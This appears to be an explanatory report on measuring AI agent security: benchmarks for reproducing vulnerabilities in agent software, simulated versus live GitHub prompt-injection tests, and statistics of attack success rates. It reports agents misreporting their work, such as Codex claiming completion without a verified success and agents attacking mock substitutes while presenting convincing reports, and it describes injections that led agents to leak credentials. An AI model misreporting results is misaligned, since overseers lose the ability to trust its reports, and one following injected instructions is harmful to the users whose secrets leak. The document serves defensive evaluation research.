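Both agents can read the source code because the benchmark represents a developer or a hired auditor checking software before release. The attack must still go through a channel the task gives the attacker, such as an API, a chat message, an uploaded file or an outside data source. If the exploiter could edit the target's files directly, it could produce the harm without any vulnerability. Liang and colleagues also require the successful exploit to match a path the analyzer reported for the same case. Otherwise, the system could get credit for finding one flaw and exploiting an easier one.

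An agent's own report that its attack succeeded is unreliable. Liang and colleagues inspected 216 runs of OpenAI's Codex with the gpt-5.1-codex model. The verifier confirmed success in 83 of them (38.4%). In another 92, Codex reported that the task was complete without a confirmed success, and in 88 of these it still had budget left. Counting these 92 runs as successes would have raised the reported success rate to 81%.

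Verifiers can also be wrong. For a flaw that crashes a text-processing library, CVE-GENIE first wrote a check that only looked for the name of the expected error in the output. Any program could print that name. A second AI agent, assigned to criticise the check, rejected it. The improved version confirmed that the vulnerable release was installed and that the error came from inside the library.

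A verifier can also miss a real success. Lotfi and colleagues had a correct exploit for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, but their automated tests could not detect its effect. The evidence appeared only when they ran the software with a tool that catches illegal memory access. Even a sound verifier checks only for the outcome it was built to detect. Each verifier in AgentXploit-Bench checks for a single outcome, so an attack that caused different damage would count as a failure.

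Researchers disagree on whether a language model can act as the verifier. *ExploitBench* uses only fixed rules, on the grounds that a model's verdicts can be biased and depend on which model is judging. He, Wu and colleagues use a model that must cite a file or log line for every point it awards, though they acknowledge that its verdicts can vary. In *NICE* (2026), a system for writing machine-checkable reproductions, one agent builds the reproduction and a validation test, a second agent runs the test and reviews the files, and people then check some of the successes. Fixed rules are better when the harm leaves a definite trace, because anyone can rerun them and get the same verdict.

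### The same 72 flaws under three conditions

AgentXploit-Bench has three modes, which help locate where an audit fails. In the analysis-only mode, the system reads the code and reports possible attack paths without running anything, and people compare its reports with the known path. In the exploit-only mode, it receives a description of the vulnerability, the dangerous operation and the attacker's goal, and has to produce a working attack. In the end-to-end mode, it gets the code and the running software but no description of the flaw, so it must find the path and then exploit it.

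Liang and colleagues (September 2026) ran AgentXploit three times in each mode with gpt-5.1-codex as the backbone model. These are the average success rates:

| Attack path | Cases | Path found from code alone | Attack confirmed, description supplied | Found and confirmed, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59 | 74.6% | 91.5% | 59.3% |
| Indirect | 13 | 59.0% | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| All | 72 | 71.8% | 88.0% | 59.3% |

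Indirect paths start in content the agent reads while working. The first percentage column does not count reproductions, because nothing was executed. The second comes closest to measuring reproduction of a published attack, because the system was given information identifying the flaw. But the system also started with an installation that the researchers had already built and tested, so the 88.0% does not reflect how hard it is to build and test one.

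In the first end-to-end run, most of AgentXploit's 29 failures came from missing the known path. This happened in 20 cases, including all five failures on indirect paths. In the other 9, it found the path but could not produce a confirmed attack. According to Liang and colleagues, the system often had trouble connecting an outside input to a dangerous operation, even when each was easy to find separately.

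With only 13 indirect cases, one case changes the rate by 7.7 percentage points, so the gap between 74.6% and 59.0% in the analysis-only mode amounts to about two cases. With so few cases, the nearly identical end-to-end rates for direct and indirect paths are also weak evidence that the two are equally difficult.

The results also depend on how much computation the system may use. Codex's average end-to-end rate rose from 38.4% to 46.3% when Liang and colleagues gave it the same allowance of tokens (small units of text) per case as AgentXploit, so a low score may partly reflect an attempt that stopped too early.

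### Why a code warning is not a reproduction

Static analysis tools read a program without running it and warn about code that looks dangerous. Lv and colleagues (November 2026) compared one such tool, Agent Audit, with two that run the software, AgentFuzz and their own AgentLens. AgentLens used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers examined the tools' findings by hand and counted only the vulnerabilities they could validate.

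| Agent tested | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

None of Agent Audit's warnings about Langflow turned out to be real, although the other two tools found real vulnerabilities in it. For example, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials, but they were harmless when the software ran. Three of its warnings about Aider were real, but Lv and colleagues also found many false alarms.

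Reading an agent's code isn't enough to tell whether the model would ever choose the tool that calls a dangerous function, or whether a permission check would stop the call. Lv and colleagues left each agent's own defences in place while testing, so their confirmed cases account for those defences. The comparison is weak evidence about which tool is best, because it covers only two agents and the creators of one of the tools ran it. It is stronger evidence that a count of warnings can't replace a count of vulnerabilities.

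Warnings from an AI auditor also need to be checked. Liang and colleagues checked all five attack paths that AgentXploit's analyzer proposed for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was a real security problem outside that scope, and two were false.

### How far has reproduction been automated?

Reproducing vulnerabilities by hand is slow. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory flaws in Linux software, or about ten hours per flaw. Several teams have since tried to automate the whole job with LLM agents. Their studies cover software in general, and newer models have superseded most of the models they tested.

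| Study | Date and model | Vulnerabilities | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | September 2025; o3 and o4-mini | 841 in open-source projects | 428 (51%) |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2025; GPT-4o | 102 in open-source projects | 71 (70%), some with human help |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | October 2025; best result with Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 in web applications and libraries | 18 (22.5%) within three tries |
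| He, Wu and colleagues | September 2026; five models | 30 in device firmware | 8 of 150 pairings of flaw and model (5.3%) |

These rates can't be ranked against each other, because the teams chose different software and supplied different information. More recently, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of 82.9% and 54.3% on two benchmarks that together contain 617 vulnerabilities, in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*. The same system did far better on one benchmark than the other, so the choice of cases matters a great deal here too.

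CVE-GENIE has the broadest result, covering 841 vulnerabilities from 440 projects. It had up to three runs at each, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. It did best on libraries and frameworks, where it reproduced 163 of 224 vulnerabilities (73%), often because a package manager could install the right version in one step. It reproduced 171 of 383 in web applications (45%) and 6 of 34 in desktop programs (18%).

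Setup problems and time or cost limits caused many of CVE-GENIE's failures. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a rival system, lists 110 setup failures, 198 runs that hit the time or cost limit and 52 other errors, which account for 360 of the 413 failures. Ullah and colleagues found that about 80% of the limit failures were cost overruns. In roughly two fifths of those, the agent got stuck while building the project, and in the rest while writing the exploit. Missing documentation was a common reason for getting stuck. CVE-GENIE could not build the forum software Discourse because its README only links to instructions elsewhere, which the agents could not open. The system also can't operate a graphical interface or read a demonstration published as an image or video.

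In the study of 80 web vulnerabilities, the agents often wrote exploits that ran but didn't trigger the vulnerability. In one test, the researchers gave the agents a running application and the location of the flaw. The best pairing, the OpenHands agent with Claude Sonnet 4, wrote an exploit that ran without errors in 70.0% of cases but triggered the vulnerability in 21.3%. Over the full task, the same pairing succeeded on 63% of prototype pollution flaws, which mostly affect JavaScript libraries that are simple to install. It succeeded on 15% of server-side request forgeries, 8% of remote code execution flaws and none of the SQL injections (attacks that alter a database query).

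Many of the hard cases needed a database, several connected services or a login. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of logins on 12 SQL injection flaws. The best pairing triggered 67% of the flaws when given a login token, 50% when the agent had to log in by itself, and 8% when it had no information about logging in. The zero in the main experiment therefore partly reflects missing access rather than an inability to write the exploit.

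*ReproBench* set a harder task. The agents received only a CVE identifier for a flaw in a router, camera or similar device, and had to find the manufacturer's software, unpack it and get it running without the device. He, Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5, running each model three times on each flaw. In 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent built and attacked an imitation of the vulnerable program. The reports from these runs often looked convincing, with working exploit code and real crashes, but the manufacturer's software had never run. Agents got no credit for running the target or triggering the flaw without evidence that the real program was involved.

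Device firmware is much harder to run than open-source agents, so the 5.3% success rate is weak evidence about agents. But Ullah and colleagues also saw agents substitute imitations for ordinary open-source software, building a mock project when they could not complete an installation. When the researchers removed the agents that criticise each stage, CVE-GENIE reproduced only 8 of 15 test cases, and false reproductions rose by 47%. The critics also rejected some valid work, so part of CVE-GENIE's 49% failure rate may come from overly strict checking.

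### What agent software adds

Attacks on agents are hard to reproduce for several of the same reasons as attacks on other software. A realistic installation may need a model service, tool servers, a messaging account and a source of outside content, all configured to work together. Advisories seldom specify which backbone model or permission settings the original reporter used, so a tester may have to guess at conditions that determine whether the attack works.

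The model also makes a failed attempt harder to interpret. If an exploit for a missing path check fails in a properly built installation, the tester can look for a fault in the exploit. If an injected document fails, the agent may never have read it, the model may not have followed the instruction in that run, or the harness may have blocked the action. To tell these apart, researchers need a log of what the model received and which tools it called, as well as the verifier's result. AgentXploit's results are consistent with this difficulty. Even with the vulnerability described in advance, it confirmed only 71.8% of the indirect attacks, and Liang and colleagues suggest that some attempts failed because the target did not take in the injected content.

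None of the four studies in the table reports a separate success rate for vulnerabilities in LLM agent software. The closest figure is for AI and machine-learning platforms, where CVE-GENIE reproduced 22 of 38 vulnerabilities (58%). That category is broader than agent software, and the vulnerabilities date from before June 2025.

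## Does a simulated test give the same answer as the real software?

Many published attack rates come from tests in which researchers replace the agent's real tools with an imitation inbox, shell or bank account and record what the model tries to do with it. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives practical reasons for avoiding live tools in large tests: many have no isolated test version, a mistake can change real customers' data, and there are limits on how often an agent can call them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and found only one that used live systems.

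Isbarov and colleagues ran the same attacks in three well-known simulators and in real GitHub workflows to see whether the results matched.

### Three ways to imitate a tool

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, simulates an agent's tools instead of running them. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 writes a plausible response, and a language model also scores the outcome. According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu has 36 toolkits and 144 test cases, and an evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with roughly eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be realistic. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu's users make harmless but vague requests, and that the emulator can create situations in which a wrong guess does damage. ToolEmu wasn't built to study prompt injection.

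*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reused ToolEmu's tool descriptions to study indirect prompt injection. Each test assumes the agent has already made the correct first tool call, and gives the model a prepared tool response containing the attacker's instruction. The attack counts as a success if the model's next action calls the attacker's chosen tool. No tool actually runs. In data-theft tests, GPT-4 generates the stolen data, and the model must also send it to the attacker for the attack to count. Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases. An agent using GPT-4 followed the attacker in 24% of them. The attacks take at most two steps, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that real ones can be more complex.

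*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the agent do the whole task, using an imitation inbox, calendar or bank account that is kept in memory and filled with dummy data. The agent's tools are small functions that read or change this data, so an email it sends early in a task is still there later. After the run, a fixed rule checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether money reached the attacker's account. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking). Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the simulator or the judge because a successful injection might fool that model too.

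Fixed rules and a fresh starting state make it easy to compare many attacks and models under the same conditions. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) chose AgentDojo to compare automated attack methods on 80 task pairs. They valued its rule that an attack succeeds only if the agent's tool calls change the environment. Two of the three helped create AgentDojo.

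The design of a simulation can still affect the results. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the attacker's text replaces the bill the user asked the agent to pay. The agent can't finish the task even if it ignores the attack, which makes the attack look more disruptive than it was. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests of GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacker controls much of what the tools return in that setting.

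### Running the real workflow

GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, runs its tests on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a new repository in the researchers' account and adds the workflow, the source files and any secrets the workflow needs. It then opens the pull request or issue that contains the attack, and GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any project.

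When the workflow ends, GitInject collects the logs and queries GitHub for the state of the repository, for example to check whether a comment containing a credential has appeared. An injection can't make this check return a false result, as it might with a model acting as judge. GitInject then deletes the repository so that nothing carries over to the next run. Because the researchers own both the attacking and the attacked accounts, no outside project is at risk.

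A live run typically takes 60 to 120 seconds and uses GitHub's paid computing time. Running a set as large as AgentDojo's 629 cases one at a time would take between 10 and 21 hours. To save time while developing attacks, Isbarov and colleagues rebuild the workflow's prompt on their own machine and send it straight to the model, which takes less than five seconds per attempt. They then check promising results with a live run.

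### The same 69 attacks, simulated and live

Isbarov and colleagues wrote ten attack tasks and adapted them to all three simulators. They combined these with two user tasks (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed automated check) and five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 100 combinations, 69 ran in every simulator and had a corresponding live result, and they call each of these an attack channel. In live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 channels and failed in 55.

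| Simulator | Real attacks detected, of 14 | False alarms, of 55 | Verdicts that match the live run, of 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 51 (73.9%) |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 55 (79.7%) |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 55 (79.7%) |

AgentDojo's errors work out as follows:

missed attacks = 10 ÷ 14 = 71.4%

false alarms = 8 ÷ 55 = 14.5%

agreement = (4 detected + 47 correctly dismissed) ÷ 69 = 73.9%

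InjecAgent and ToolEmu agree with the real software more often than AgentDojo because they predicted failure for every channel. The attacks failed on 55 of the 69 channels, so always predicting failure gives 79.7% agreement without running a test. AgentDojo predicted success for 12 channels. It was right about 4 of them and wrong about 8, so it had 51 correct verdicts instead of 55.

Agreement is a poor measure here because it depends so heavily on how many attacks fail. Averaging the accuracy on successful attacks with the accuracy on failed attacks removes this effect. AgentDojo was right about 28.6% of the successful attacks and 85.5% of the failed ones, an average of 57%. The other two were right about 0% and 100%, an average of 50%, which is the expected score for a coin toss. AgentDojo was the most informative of the three, but only slightly, and just 4 of the 12 successes it predicted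 were real.

These figures don't show how often simulators are wrong about attacks in general. Isbarov and colleagues chose six of the ten tasks because they depend on something that exists only on a live GitHub machine, and two because GitHub's infrastructure blocks them. The other two were controls, which a simulator should be able to represent. A set with more ordinary tasks would probably produce fewer disagreements. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks AgentDojo missed is wide, from 45.4% to 88.3%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the channels are independent when they are variations on ten tasks.

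### What the simulators leave out

In the missed attacks, the simulator could record a failure even when the model did exactly what the attacker wanted. In one case, an earlier step of the real workflow had left a credential on the machine. When the model followed the injected instruction and looked for it, the real shell returned the credential. The simulated shell had no credential, so it returned nothing and the attack appeared to fail.

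The false alarms had the opposite cause. GitHub's workflow ran the agent inside a sandbox that hid some credentials from it, and network rules stopped it from sending data to outside addresses. The simulators enforced neither restriction, so an attack could succeed in the simulation and fail on the real machine. Leaving out permissions and trigger rules can also cause false alarms. For example, the attack that worked from the project owner's account never started from an outsider's, but Isbarov and colleagues expect that a simulator like AgentDojo would have reported it as a serious vulnerability.

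Simulated success rates can be too high or too low, so researchers can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic benchmarks consistently report more unsafe behavior. But their main example compares benchmarks with different tasks, so realism may not explain the difference. The GitInject comparison is better evidence of the effect of realism because it keeps the attack, the model and the user's task the same.

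A simulator can also leave out the flaw. In the earlier example of the document and the file tool, the real tool's author forgot to check the path. A simulated file tool is different code, written by the benchmark's developers. It may have no files outside the permitted folder, or it may check paths correctly. Either way, the test can show whether the model would request the outside file, but it can't reproduce the vulnerability in the advisory.

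Results can change even between two kinds of artificial test. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus on 600 attack tasks under four sets of safety instructions, or 12,000 combinations. In one version of the test, the model only read a description of its tools, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its answer went along with the attack. In the other, the model could use working tools in a sandbox, and fixed rules checked for harm.

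The sandbox recorded 347 harms, 291 of them in combinations that the text test had not flagged. By these counts, harm occurred in 3.1% of the 1,834 flagged combinations and 2.9% of the others, so the text test's verdict was almost no help in predicting harm in the sandbox. Tian and colleagues called the model separately for each version, so chance variation between its answers probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

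### In defence of simulation

Isbarov and colleagues point out that none of the three simulators was meant to reproduce GitHub's machines, and they don't present the errors as a flaw in the benchmarks. They criticize the missing state, and expect that a simulator with the relevant credentials and restrictions would come closer to the live results. The comparison also depends on how they adapted the tasks. ToolEmu's emulating model could in principle have generated a convincing fake credential, but in their adapted version the simulated shell returned nothing or an error for the attacks that needed live state.

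Adding the missing state is hard when nobody knows in advance which details matter. Isbarov and colleagues discovered the stored credential only by running the workflow, after the sandbox and network rules had blocked three simpler attempts. Once researchers find such a detail, they can add it to a simulator and test many models against it with few resources.

### Choosing a test to fit the question

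Simulators suit questions about the backbone model, such as whether one model follows injected instructions more often than another or whether a defence makes a model more resistant. These comparisons need many runs under the same conditions. InjecAgent isolates the model's reaction to a hostile tool result, while AgentDojo also shows whether the agent can carry an attack through several steps and still finish the user's task. ToolEmu is more useful for exploring what an agent might do with a vague request, including with tools that would take a lot of work to set up.

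A live test is the better way to learn whether a published attack harms a particular version and configuration of an agent, but the result applies only to that configuration. An attack that GitHub's network rules block may work in a project with looser rules. Live tools can also make a result harder to repeat. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) lets researchers replay an agent's recorded tool calls without calling the model again, but notes that some real tools are nondeterministic.

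Several newer benchmarks run the real tools or harness and imitate only the external services. *AgentCanary* (2026) runs real file and shell operations in a container, with local substitutes for email and business services. *HarnessRisk* (2026) runs real harnesses, including OpenClaw, with fake credentials and mock services. Such a setup could reproduce the missing path check, because the agent's own file tool would run, but it could miss a restriction that a real email provider enforces. *LivePI* (2026) instead gives OpenClaw a real server, test accounts on Gmail and messaging platforms, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. To make such results comparable, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that researchers report the agent's permissions and the versions of the model and harness.

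Researchers could also use a simulator to pick promising attacks and test only those live. In the GitInject comparison, screening with AgentDojo would have cut the live tests from 69 channels to 12, but it would have discarded 10 of the 14 attacks that worked.

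## How is attack success counted, and how certain is the count?

Researchers usually summarise repeated tests of an attack, whether simulated or live, as an attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all counted attempts

If an attack works in 12 of 20 attempts, its attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. That figure depends on which attempts the researchers counted and what they accepted as success, so two careful teams can report different rates for the same runs.

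### When the agent never meets the attack

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) separated injections that the model resisted from those that the agent never read because it finished its task first. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted 20 tasks, with the attacker's text in the result of one of the first five tools it was due to call.

| Tool result with the injection | Succeeded | Resisted | Never reached | ASR, all 20 attempts | ASR, attempts that reached it |
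|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% (4 of 7) |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% (0 of 1) |

Moving the text from the first result to the second cut the overall ASR by two thirds. Among attempts in which the agent reached the text, the rate fell much less, from 67% to 57%. Most of the overall drop came from agents that finished before reaching the text. The zeros in the last two rows are even weaker evidence of resistance, because every task was designed around three tools and the agent rarely made a fourth or fifth call.

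Counting all attempts estimates how often the attack would work on these tasks. Counting only the attempts in which the agent reached the attack text better measures the model's susceptibility, which matters if a different task would make the agent read further. But the second rate compares different sets of tasks, since the agents that reached the second tool mostly had tasks that required it, such as summarising a file. Rashidi also inferred whether an agent had reached the text from its number of tool calls. This isn't always reliable, because agents can call tools out of order, as one did when it called the third tool first.

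The same distinction changes the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an ASR of 0% in every position. With the injection in the first result, it answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool. It resisted in the other 11, so the evidence of resistance is 0 successes in 11 attempts.

An agent may never reach the injected text, so researchers can start each test at the injection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions from the point where the injected text appears. The resulting success rate doesn't account for the chance that an agent would fail to reach that point in a full run. Replaying a session on a different model can also produce unexpected behaviour, according to the report.

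### Partial success, full success and lost work

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, ran 14,560 tests in August 2026 on an open-source agent framework with DeepSeek V4 Flash as its model. For most attacks, full success meant the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with the right details, such as the attacker's email address. Under the team's fixed rules, a call with a crucial detail wrong was a partial success. A language model also judged the same runs.

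The two methods gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% under the rules and 5.3% under the model, but different rates of partial success, 2.0% and 7.3%. The attack success rate for the same runs therefore ranges from 5.3% to 12.6%, depending on the method and whether partial successes count.

An average can also combine very different harms. Three of the 35 attacker goals only required the agent to output a particular string, and the other 32 required an action such as sending an email or transferring money. By the language model's verdicts, full success was 35.7% for the output goals and 2.5% for the actions. Each goal had the same number of runs, so the overall rate was:

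(3 × 35.7% + 32 × 2.5%) ÷ 35 = 5.3%

The three output goals therefore produced more than half of the full successes but made up less than a tenth of the tests. Ying and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of goal separately.

Other studies record several outcomes for each run. The judge in *LivePI* decides separately whether the attack influenced the agent and whether it achieved its goal. *DefenseComposer* (2026) also logs every tool call that changes outside data, which reveals attacks that only partly succeeded. Such a call isn't necessarily harmful, because the user's own task may require it.

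An attack can also stop an agent from doing its normal work without achieving anything else. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents to resist injections, therefore measure how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack. An agent that halts whenever it sees suspicious text prevents the harm but leaves the user's task undone. They trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version with the lowest ASR, 15.0% under the most successful of three attacks, completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack, compared with 40.2% before training.

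An agent may also finish the user's task and carry out the attack, so *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores the two independently. Sometimes the attacker wants to cause disruption or run up costs. One of the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tested on GitHub makes an agent do unnecessary paid work. A run on Claude Opus 4.7 cost the project owner $1.11 when the agent complied and still cost $0.32 when it refused.

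### State checks and language-model judges

When an attack changes the system's state, researchers can use a fixed rule to test how reliable a language-model judge is. Hofer and colleagues (June 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with AgentDojo's state checks.

The judge caught every real success, so its recall was 100%. Its precision, the share of its reported successes that were real, was 52.3% for attacks against the small open model Qwen3-4B and 29.4% for attacks against GPT-5. Its overall accuracy was 53.1% for Qwen3-4B and 85.9% for GPT-5.

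These figures are enough to work out how far the judge would have inflated the ASR. With perfect recall, every error is a false alarm, so false alarms made up 14.1% of the GPT-5 attempts. Real successes were then:

14.1% × 0.294 ÷ (1 − 0.294) = 5.9%

The judge would have reported the sum of the two, about 20%, when the real rate was about 6%. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives a reported rate of about 98% and a real rate of about 51%. The judge would have inflated the rate by a factor of 3.4 for the first model and 1.9 for Qwen3-4B, which would also have distorted the comparison between them.

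This judge's task was harder than most because it was given only the agent's first response and was meant to guide an automated search for attacks by rewarding partial progress. A judge with the full record and a narrower question would probably do better. Hofer and colleagues took their published ASRs from the state checks rather than this judge.

A judge is hard to avoid when the harm leaves no such trace, as when a reviewing agent misses a defect. For those cases, Isbarov and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, gave it written criteria, and read every verdict themselves. They also ran the reviews without the attack to see whether the agent normally reported the defect, since a defect it would have missed anyway would otherwise look like a successful attack.

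Researchers can make judging errors less likely by giving the judge a narrower task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a program first extracts the relevant text, such as the body of one email. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then answers one yes-or-no question about that text three times, and the majority answer counts. It doesn't see the rest of the run or learn which model produced the text. Repeating the question reduces the effect of random variation, but all three answers can share the same mistake.

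*ASPI* (2026) uses AgentDojo's rules wherever they apply, and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges where success depends on meaning. It counts ambiguous cases as failures, so its rates are more likely to be too low than too high. When there are too many verdicts to check by hand, checking a random sample and reporting false alarms and missed successes separately would let readers correct the rate.

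### What a handful of runs can establish

Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and on GitHub every attack either worked all five times or failed all five. An attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate well above zero. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

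The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When there are no successes, *p* is 0 and the upper end simplifies to:

*z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

If an attack fails in all five runs, the upper bound on its true success rate is 3.84 ÷ 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack with that rate would still fail five times in a row about 6% of the time. By the same calculation, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

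| Runs with no success | Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 73 | just under 5% |
| 381 | just under 1% |

Mid-range success rates are uncertain too. Rashidi's 12 successes in 20 attempts have a confidence interval from 38.7% to 78.1%. In another of Rashidi's experiments, text that claimed authority succeeded in 60% of 20 attempts, and a plainly worded request in 25%. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Rashidi estimates that reliably detecting a difference that large takes about 28 attempts with each wording.

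These calculations assume that the runs are independent. When Isbarov and colleagues compared simulators with GitHub, they ran each attack channel five times in each simulator. The five runs always agreed, so they counted each channel once. AgentDojo's 10 misses in 14 channels therefore have an interval of 45.4% to 88.3%. Counting every run would have given 50 misses in 70 and an interval of about 60% to 81%. The estimate would have looked twice as precise, even though the extra runs added almost no information about other channels.

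A narrow confidence interval doesn't make a measurement valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks with more runs, from systematic error, which does not. Ying and colleagues' 5.6% comes from 14,560 runs, so its sampling error would be about 0.4 percentage points if the runs were independent. But their two judging methods differed by 5.3 points on partial success.

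An interval also doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of AgentDojo's office tasks against an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, and the best succeeded in 81%. The model is long out of date, but nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first.

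### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send many emails may need only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

CAISI's 2025 tests show why this formula can overstate the risk. CAISI tried attacks with five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%.

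This is probably because some attacks were easy and others nearly impossible. Suppose four attacks each work 71% of the time and a fifth never works. The average success rate for one attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four have almost certainly worked at least once and the fifth still hasn't, so the average is 80%. The five goals actually tested also differed greatly in severity, from sending a stranger a harmless email to running a malicious program, and neither average reflects that.

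*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which concerns attempts to get harmful answers from chat models, handles this variation by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The expected share with at least one success in *N* attempts is then:

1 − B(α, β + *N*) ÷ B(α, β)

B is the beta function. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, the average probability is 5%, but most requests fall below that and a few are far above it. After 20 attempts, the formula gives about 44%, compared with 64% when every request has the same 5% chance.

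Two attacks with the same ASR can therefore pose different risks to someone facing repeated attempts. Hofer and colleagues tested two versions of an automated attack on GPT-5. One tailored its text to each task and had an ASR of 4.5%, and the other used text meant to work on any task and had an ASR of 4.7%. They repeated the search for a working attack four times and tested each result six times. The tailored version succeeded at least once on about 14% of the tasks, and the general version on 30%.

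Papers should state how many attempts each percentage is based on. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates based on different numbers of attempts to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

### Thousands of successes, a few attacks

Automated tools can generate thousands of successful injections, but many may be the same attack in different words. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and succeeded at least once on 68.8% of the combinations. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33.4%.

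They then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and tested them on 40 other tasks with three attacks that were not in the training data. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B and used two training methods for each model. If PISmith's larger collection covered more weaknesses, the copies trained on it should have been harder to attack. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

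| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference was bigger than two tasks. For Llama, the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those rows hardly test the effect of size. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the 40 tasks were chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that more successes don't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that they usually make it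 worse.

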